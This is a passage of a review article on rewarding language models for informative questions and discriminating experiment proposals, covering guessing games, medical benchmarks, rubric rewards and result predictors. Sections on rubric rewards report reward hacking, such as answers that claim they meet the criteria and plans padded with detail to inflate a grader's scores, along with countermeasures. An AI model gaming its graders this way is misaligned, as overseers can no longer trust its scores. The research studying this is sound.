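Most of these methods reward a question only for the information in its own reply. This can go wrong when one test makes another more useful. Suppose Ana's laptop has a 50% chance of being too slow to play any film, and Ana and Ben could check it at a friend's flat. For someone who is undecided between the router and the line, the options compare like this:

| Plan | Information from the first step | Information after both steps |
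|---|---|---|
| Cable test, then repeat it with the same laptop | 0.07 bits | 0.10 bits |
| Check the laptop, borrowing another if it is too slow, then cable test | 0 | 0.19 bits |

Checking the laptop reveals nothing about the fault, so it would never come first if each step were chosen only for its immediate information. But it makes the cable test much more informative, and the plan that begins with it does better overall.

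AR-BED can reward several steps at once by adding up the information from the next K questions:

$$R = \sum_{k=0}^{K-1} \gamma^k\, \mathrm{EIG}_{t+k}$$

The factor γ, which is below 1, gives later information less weight. With K = 2 and γ = 0.5, checking the laptop first scores 0 + 0.5 × 0.19, or about 0.10. Starting with the cable test scores 0.07 + 0.5 × 0.04, or about 0.09, where 0.04 is the number of bits that repeating the test adds. The laptop check scores slightly higher, and its lead would be much larger if γ were 0.9.

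Kriz and colleagues tried this on an artificial medical problem with 32 diseases and 25 tests. Twenty-four of the tests are split into three groups of eight, and only one group works for each patient. The remaining test reveals which group works but nothing about the disease. A small model trained with a one-step reward tended to start with a test for the disease, while a model trained with a two-step reward learned to check which group works first. The two-step model was slightly behind after one test. After five, a program could identify the disease from the two-step model's test results in 75% of cases, compared with 30% for the one-step model. Each figure comes from a single training run, but the one-step reward does not encourage the better first test.

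The benefit was much smaller in ordinary Twenty Questions. Over the next three questions, the two-step model gained about 0.02 bits more per question than the one-step model, and looking three steps ahead did no better than looking two. A question that splits the animals evenly now usually leaves good questions for later, so there is less to gain from planning ahead. Laboratory work is probably more like the medical problem, because scientists spend much of their time calibrating instruments and running pilot studies, which may reveal nothing about the theory in dispute.

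### From guessing games to medical cases

ASIG and AR-BED have both been tested on MediQ, a benchmark that simulates a medical consultation. A model playing the doctor starts with part of a patient's record, asks for more information, and has to answer a multiple-choice question. Another model plays the patient and can see the full record.

| Model asking the questions | Cases | Before training | After training |
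|---|---|---|---|
| ASIG, 7B | MediQ | 46.7% | 47.6% |
| ASIG, 14B | MediQ | 54.1% | 54.2% |
| AR-BED | 95 in dermatology | 90.5% | 94.7% |
| AR-BED | 92 in other specialties | 84.8% | 90.2% |

The scores for the two methods aren't comparable. Hartmann and colleagues used models trained on everyday categories such as furniture and sports, and those models also had to decide when to stop asking and what the answer was. ASIG barely changed their accuracy. MediQ has about 1,400 cases, so a gain of 0.9 points would mean about a dozen more correct answers. After training, the 7B model gave premature wrong answers a little less often, but the 14B model gave them slightly more often.

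In the test of AR-BED, the model asked exactly five questions and GPT-5 made the diagnosis, which explains why the scores were high from the start. Kriz and colleagues used a model trained on guessing games about diseases in dermatology, neurology and gastroenterology, not the one trained on animals. The dermatology cases in the table have diagnoses that weren't on the dermatology training list, and the other cases come from specialties outside those three.

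The gains amount to four more correct diagnoses out of 95 and five more out of 92. Each percentage has a standard error of about three points, so chance could explain much of the improvement. A real but modest benefit is more likely because GPT-5 also gave the correct diagnosis a higher probability after the trained model's questions, 79% instead of 76% in dermatology and 78% instead of 73% elsewhere. The result shows at most that practice on medical games helps with medical questions, and nobody has yet shown that practice on games about animals helps with them too.

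### Copying a program's questions and beliefs

A model can also learn by imitating a program that asks good questions. Li, Chang and Garcia (2026), in *Learning What to Ask and What to Believe*, built a teaching program for three puzzles and had Llama 3.1 8B imitate it. The program keeps a probability distribution over the possible answers, asks the question with the highest expected information gain, and updates the distribution after each reply. In one puzzle, the model has to work out three hidden electronic circuits from 18 tests, and in another it has to find a secret word among 40. In the third, it asks a simulated user to compare ten pairs of films and then recommends a film.

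Some versions of the model imitated only the program's questions and final answers. Others also wrote down the program's current inferences before each question, such as which words were still possible.

| Puzzle | Untrained | Imitates questions and answers | Also writes beliefs | Teaching program |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Circuits: all three correct | 0% | 92% | 93% | 100% |
| Films: recommends the user's favorite | 3% | 9% | 35% | 41% |
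| Words: average attempts | 32.0 | 19.2 | 3.4 | 2.3 |

Even when the trained model missed the user's favorite film, it usually came close. On a scale from 0 (the best film) to 1 (the worst), its average recommendation improved from 0.50, which is chance, to 0.10.

The middle columns show that asking good questions isn't enough. In the circuit puzzle, the replies give most of the answer, so imitating the questions is nearly enough. In the film puzzle, the model has to infer the user's tastes from the replies, and the version without written beliefs gathered useful evidence but couldn't work out what followed from it. Its recommendations hardly improved when Li and colleagues gave it the teaching program's questions and replies, but much of the lost accuracy came back when they had a program draw the best conclusion from the replies to the model's own questions.

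The choice of questions still mattered. Models that imitated a program asking random questions decoded all three circuits in 50% of cases, compared with 92% for those that imitated informative questions. A more exact teaching program wasn't always better. Models that imitated a program with exact probabilities decoded all three circuits in 64% of cases, possibly because that program chose less predictably among equally good questions. Models that imitated Llama 3.1 70B solved almost nothing.

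This skill did not carry over to new puzzles. Li and colleagues trained models on two of the puzzles and tested them on the third, in all three combinations, and the models did about as well as with no training. They seem to have learned a separate procedure for each puzzle instead of a general habit of asking informative questions. This result is less hopeful than Paprika's improvement on the slot machines, perhaps because Paprika used a larger variety of tasks or because it trained the model on its own successes instead of a program's.

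### What these games leave out

All these games have one questioner with one set of beliefs, whereas a disagreement involves at least two sets. When Ana is 90% sure that the router is failing and Ben is 10% sure, a reward that treats all the answers as equally likely overrates the cable test for both of them. A more suitable reward would be how much the test should narrow the gap between their estimates, which is 8 to 10 percentage points for the cable test and less than one point for Ana's wireless test.

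The games also contain no rival theories. Nobody has to derive a prediction from competing answers such as a horse and a trout, because GPT-5 already knows whether a trout lives in water. With 200 animals, the skill is to find a property that about half of them share. With two theories, the main task is to work out how likely each one makes an observation, for example that a film would play smoothly with a probability of 0.7 under one and 0.2 under the other. In AR-BED, GPT-5 does this task.

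Finally, the players never argue about what a reply means. Someone who hears that the animal doesn't live in water crosses off the trout. People in a dispute may argue about what a result means, so a good test would address excuses such as a faulty laptop in advance. None of these methods rewards a model for designing such a test.

Developers could build some of this into a game by giving two simulated players different starting beliefs, making the replies noisy, including an instrument that sometimes fails, and rewarding the model for narrowing the gap between the players' beliefs. But the reward program would still need the probability of each result under each theory. The game's designer can set those probabilities, whereas the two sides in a real dispute may not agree on them.

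## Rewarding experiment proposals that have no answer key

In a real dispute, nobody has a complete list of explanations or knows which one is true, as the designer of an animal guessing game does. Running every experiment that a model proposes would also cost too much. Developers have found other ways to reward open proposals, though they designed none of them to reward separating two hypotheses. They predict what experts would think of a proposal, check it against a list drawn from a published paper, predict the experiment's results, or observe how other models respond.

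### Predicting experts' opinions

Sharma, Vats and colleagues (2026), in *IntelliAsk*, trained a model to ask the kind of questions that good reviewers ask about research papers. Experts read machine-learning papers and judged 572 questions, some by human reviewers and some by language models, on three yes-or-no criteria:

- *Effort.* Answering takes real thought, not just quoting a line from the paper.
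- *Evidence.* The question points to particular results, assumptions or arguments.
- *Grounding.* The question concerns this paper's content and wouldn't fit almost any other.

The researchers used these judgments to train a reward model, IntelliReward, to predict how an expert would judge a question. A 32B model then wrote several questions about each paper, and training reinforced the ones that IntelliReward scored highest. When experts scored questions out of 3, those from human reviewers averaged 1.57, those from OpenAI's o3 0.80, those from the trained model 0.66 and those from Gemini 2.5 Pro 0.60.

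The experts didn't score Qwen3-32B, the model training started from, so their scores can't show how much the training helped. By IntelliReward's own scoring, the total rose from 0.28 to 0.55, but the evidence score didn't improve.

IntelliReward's judgments matched the experts' 72% of the time, compared with 53% for GPT-5's. The 72% may be less impressive than it looks, because most of the models' questions failed most of the criteria. If the test contained equal numbers of questions from the human reviewers and each of the three models in the original comparison, a judge that failed every question on every criterion would be right about 75% of the time.

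### Checklists from published papers

In *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards*, Goel, Hazra and colleagues (2025) set out to train a model to write better research plans. For each of 6,872 machine-learning papers, one model described the problem the researchers had faced and listed 15 requirements for a good plan. Another model kept the best ten. For example, one requirement for a project on rewriting the instructions for software tools was a way to decide when to stop rewriting.

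The model in training, Qwen3-30B, was given only the problem. A frozen copy of the same model graded its plans using the checklist, or rubric. A requirement counted as met only if the relevant part of the plan followed all seven general guidelines, such as being specific and having no overlooked flaws. The reward was the fraction of requirements met, minus 1 if the plan ran over 750 words or ignored the required format. The frozen copy can usefully grade the plans because checking a plan against a list is easier than writing one.

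Twenty-five experts compared plans for 100 problems and preferred the trained model's in 70% of comparisons. When asked which plan investigates confounders and competing hypotheses more thoroughly, with robust experiments, they chose the trained model's 72.5% of the time. That question comes close to asking about discriminating tests, so the result is encouraging, but the experts judged whole plans and nobody counted how many experiments would have separated the hypotheses. The experts also found the trained model's plans less feasible, preferring them on that criterion only 36% of the time.

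After about 120 training steps, the frozen copy's scores kept rising but began to diverge from those of a stronger grader, Claude Sonnet 4. Later plans contained unnecessary details that may have inflated the frozen copy's scores, so Goel and colleagues kept the version from step 100.

### When the grader is wrong, and when the checklist is

In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) distinguish a grader that misapplies a checklist from a checklist that leaves something out. They trained models on medical and science questions with either a weak or a strong grader, then compared the grades with those from three leading models. With the weak grader, GPT-4o-mini, all three models rejected 39% of the newly credited medical items early in training and 65% by the end. With the strong grader, the share stayed between 15% and 21%.

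The most common mistake, a third of all cases, was to give credit for a requirement with several parts when the answer met only some of them. This would matter a lot for disputes, because a grader might give full credit to a plan that states only one side's prediction when the checklist requires both.

Improving the grader didn't solve the other problem. On medical questions with the strong grader, judges who used the checklists preferred the trained model's answers for 85.8% of questions, while the same kinds of judges without them preferred the original model's answers for 78.4%. The trained model's answers were more complete, but also longer, less relevant and less accurate. About 90% of the checklists' weight was for including something and under 9% was for avoiding errors or other faults. That probably explains the difference, though Mahmoud and colleagues didn't test it by changing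 the weights.

Other researchers have tried to limit this kind of gaming. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) randomly omits criteria during training and tracks the gap between the training judge's scores and those of a stronger judge from another model family. In *OPD Before RL* (2026), some answers earned credit by stating that they were correct or met the criteria. The paper therefore requires the judge to quote the text that earns each point, and removes the point if the quotation is missing or is only a heading. In one training run, all eight answers got full marks on 41% of prompts, so the checklist scores for those prompts could not be used to favor one answer over another.

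### Predicting a result in place of running the experiment

Lin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Learn to Improve Language Models*, train a model to propose changes to how a small language model is built or trained, and reward each proposal for its expected result. They estimate that testing the 25,600 proposals in a typical training run would cost over $16 million, so GPT-6 Sol instead reads the records of 100 real experiments and predicts how much each proposal would help. This prediction is the main part of the reward. They also penalize repeated and unworkable proposals and give unusual ones a small bonus.

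Training could favor proposals that the predictor overrates. Lin and colleagues therefore paused training three times to run some of the highest-rated proposals and add the true results to the records, for a total of 200 real experiments. For comparison, they also trained a version that kept the original 100 records throughout. Its predictor ranked pairs of proposals correctly 72% of the time early on but only 37% by step 128, which is worse than guessing. The predictor with updated records was right 61% of the time at that step.

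This happened with one change to the training of NanoChat, a small model. The predictor forecast that the change would help, but a real run showed that it did harm. The share of NanoChat proposals containing the change grew from 30% to 79% when the records were not updated, and fell to 8% when they were.

Lin and colleagues tested the trained model on 60 cases involving ordinary language models. Its proposals reduced the number of bits needed to encode each byte of text by 0.017 on average, compared with 0.006 for GPT-6 Sol with 300 experimental records. But 12 cases from the Qwen3 family accounted for almost four fifths of the total gain. The trained model beat GPT-6 Sol in only 52% of the 60 cases, and it lost all 17 NanoChat cases. It won 72% of another 18 cases involving diffusion models, which can fill in words out of order.

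This is strong evidence that a predicted result can guide training if somebody keeps checking the predictor. But the reward is still based on improvement, and an experiment that explains *why* a change helps may not improve anything.

### Questions that split two models

*ASK-E* (Pratt, Park et al., 2026) comes closest to rewarding separation. A model has to write a math question that exactly one of two other models will answer correctly. It first tries four questions on those two models and sees how they do. A separate model then works out the answer to the final question three times, and the attempt counts only if all three answers agree.

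Gemini 3.1 Pro did best, succeeding in 44.9% of attempts across 190 pairs of solvers. When it wrote questions without trying any first, it succeeded only 16.3% of the time. Asking each side of a dispute a few questions before proposing a test might help in the same way.

In training, Pratt and colleagues gave a reward of 1 if exactly one solver was right, 0.2 if both were and −0.2 if neither was, plus a bonus for variety. Over 200 steps, a small Qwen model's success rate rose in all three training runs. Its average scores on standard math benchmarks mostly rose slightly, although the training didn't reward it for solving problems.

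A model could cheat by asking for the result of a coin flip. If both solvers and the checking model answered at random, exactly one solver would match the checker half the time, which is higher than Gemini's score. Requiring the checker to give the same answer three times reduces this to one time in eight. Pratt and colleagues used this requirement in the benchmark but not in training, where the checker answered only once. They report seeing no such cheating.

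Luck can produce a split even with a proper question. Two equally good solvers that each have a 50% chance of answering correctly will split half the time. The weaker solver was the one that answered correctly in only 8.8% of Gemini's successes, so most splits probably reflect real differences in ability. That figure is somewhat too low because the researchers used the same questions to decide which solver was weaker. Asking each solver the question several times would give a better measure.

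### High scores without a discriminating test

Each of these rewards could give a high score to a proposal that does nothing to settle Ana and Ben's dispute:

| Source of the reward | What it mainly rewards | A proposal that could score well |
|---|---|---|
| Experts' opinions | Thoughtful, specific questions | "Why did the film stall eleven times on Tuesday and twice on Wednesday, on the same laptop?" |
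| A checklist | Complete plans | A detailed schedule with spare laptops and backup dates, using only the wireless connection |
| A predicted result | Expected improvement | Lowering the picture quality, which should reduce stalls whichever fault is real |
| Other models' answers | The right difficulty | A puzzle about network speeds that only one of two models can solve |

It would be better for a developer to get predictions from each side than to add "separates the hypotheses" to a checklist. With the checklist, the grader would have to judge what each side expects, and the model would learn to write whatever convinces the grader.

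### A proposal: reward the distance between rival predictions

The following procedure is a proposal, and nobody seems to have trained a model with it yet.

1. The model describes a test, lists the possible results, and states how probable each result is under each side's hypothesis.
2. An advocate for each side sees the procedure, but not the model's numbers or arguments, and gives its own probabilities, assuming that its own hypothesis is true.
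3. A program scores the distance between the advocates' predictions and subtracts something for cost. It also penalizes the model for misstating what either side predicts.
4. Researchers run some of the highest-scoring tests and compare the results with the predictions.

The advocates could be people, but training needs thousands of judgments, so most would have to be language models that have read one side's arguments. A suitable distance between the predictions $p_A$ and $p_B$ is

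$$D = H\left[\frac{p_A + p_B}{2}\right] - \frac{H[p_A] + H[p_B]}{2}$$

where H is entropy. This equals the expected information gain for someone who is undecided between the two hypotheses, so the cable test still scores 0.19 bits and the wireless test 0.014.

Step 2 protects against invented disagreement. If the model overrated the wireless test by claiming that Ben gives a stall a probability of only 0.3, his advocate's figure of 0.8 would lower the score from 0.30 bits to 0.014. The program also needs numbers from both sides to compute a score, so it can't give credit for half an answer, which the graders in the study by Mahmoud and colleagues often did.

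The advocates could still exaggerate. If Ana's advocate gave a probability of 0.99 for a smooth film over the cable and Ben's gave 0.01, the cable test would score 0.92 bits. Training can discourage this by using the results from step 4 to penalize each advocate based on its Brier score, which is lowest on average for honest probabilities.

Ana's and Ben's best answers depend on when this penalty applies. Ana starts out only 80% sure that the router is failing. If the penalty applies to her whichever fault turns out to be real, her best answer is 0.6, because she has to allow for Ben being right. Ben's is 0.3, and the cable test then seems to provide only 0.07 bits. To get Ana's 0.7 and Ben's 0.2, the penalty should apply to Ana only when the router later proves to be the cause, and to Ben only when the line does. That requires some other way of eventually finding out the cause, such as a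 technician's visit.

Researchers could choose which tests to run as Lin and colleagues did, by running those the reward currently rates highest, since errors in those ratings damage training most. They should also reject tests that nobody can carry out. Otherwise the model could propose attaching a perfect fault detector to the router, and the two advocates would predict completely different results, each correctly given its own position.

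### Parts that researchers have tried

A strong model can already find a test for which two explanations predict different results. In *Can LLMs Uncover Hidden Physical Laws through Free Exploration?* (2026), GPT-6 Astra investigated a simulated world where a red ball and a blue ball changed colors when they collided and changed back when they collided again. Either the balls were exchanging colors or each was flipping between red and blue. The model then collided two red balls. Both would have turned blue if each ball flipped, but they stayed red, as they would if the balls exchanged colors.

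The same study shows why the reward should allow for an ordinary explanation that neither side has proposed. In a control world with normal physics, the researchers rejected 36.1% of the models' reports for claiming altered laws or giving unsupported explanations. DeepSeek-Flash, for example, attributed a ball's longer roll to a low-friction tile, but the ball had already been moving when the model pushed it.

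*Automated Adversarial Collaboration for Advancing Theory Building in the Cognitive Sciences* (Chandramouli, Kachergis and Jagadish, 2026) combined several of the proposed parts but did not train a model on the outcome. Language-model agents represented three theories of how people sort things into categories. In each round, a program mapped where the theories' predictions diverged, the agents proposed experiments, and the program ran the one with the highest expected information gain. The system recorded predictions before it saw the result.

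The results came from simulated people who followed one of the theories, with some answers replaced by random ones. With no random answers, the system always identified the right theory. With more than 10% random answers, it could no longer identify RULEX, the theory that people learn a rule and memorize the exceptions. Chandramouli and colleagues suspect that the language model was better at writing programs for the other two theories. An advocate could distort the proposed reward in the same way if it made predictions that its theory's real supporters would not. The study also didn't compare the chosen experiments with random ones, so it can't show how much choosing them helped.

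Advocates also need to agree on the analysis in advance. Fa and Culjak (2026), in *Sound Agentic Science Requires Adversarial Experiments*, gave two AI agents the same American health survey. One was told to find that people with more vitamin D in their blood are less depressed, and the other to find no relationship. Both succeeded using defensible methods. The first found that depression scores were 0.045 points lower for each 10 units of vitamin D. The second found almost no difference, but its margin of error ran from about 0.05 points lower to 0.06 points higher. That range includes the first agent's estimate, so the two results don't contradict each other. The second agent had found an analysis too imprecise to detect the effect, and an advocate who predicts no effect can easily protect that prediction in the same way.

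If the advocates are language models, their probabilities will also need checking, or the models will need further training, since *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?* found that even leading models were badly calibrated on biology.

No published study seems to have trained a model on records of adversarial collaborations or on rival predictions from preregistered plans. New collaborations keep appearing, and *Theoretical adversarial collaboration* (2026) lists recent ones on the philosophy of ordinary language, theories of envy, and coercion in psychiatry. It also describes a five-step procedure for disputes about theory, in which the two sides try to agree on what would answer the critic and what would show that the theory needs revising. Records of those agreements would be useful training examples, but many would give arguments in words and lack the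 probabilities that the proposed reward needs.

A developer would therefore probably have to train the model on simulated disputes like the one over categorization and keep the few real collaborations for checking the trained model. In a simulated dispute, the theory that produced the data is known, and a program can run any test the model proposes.
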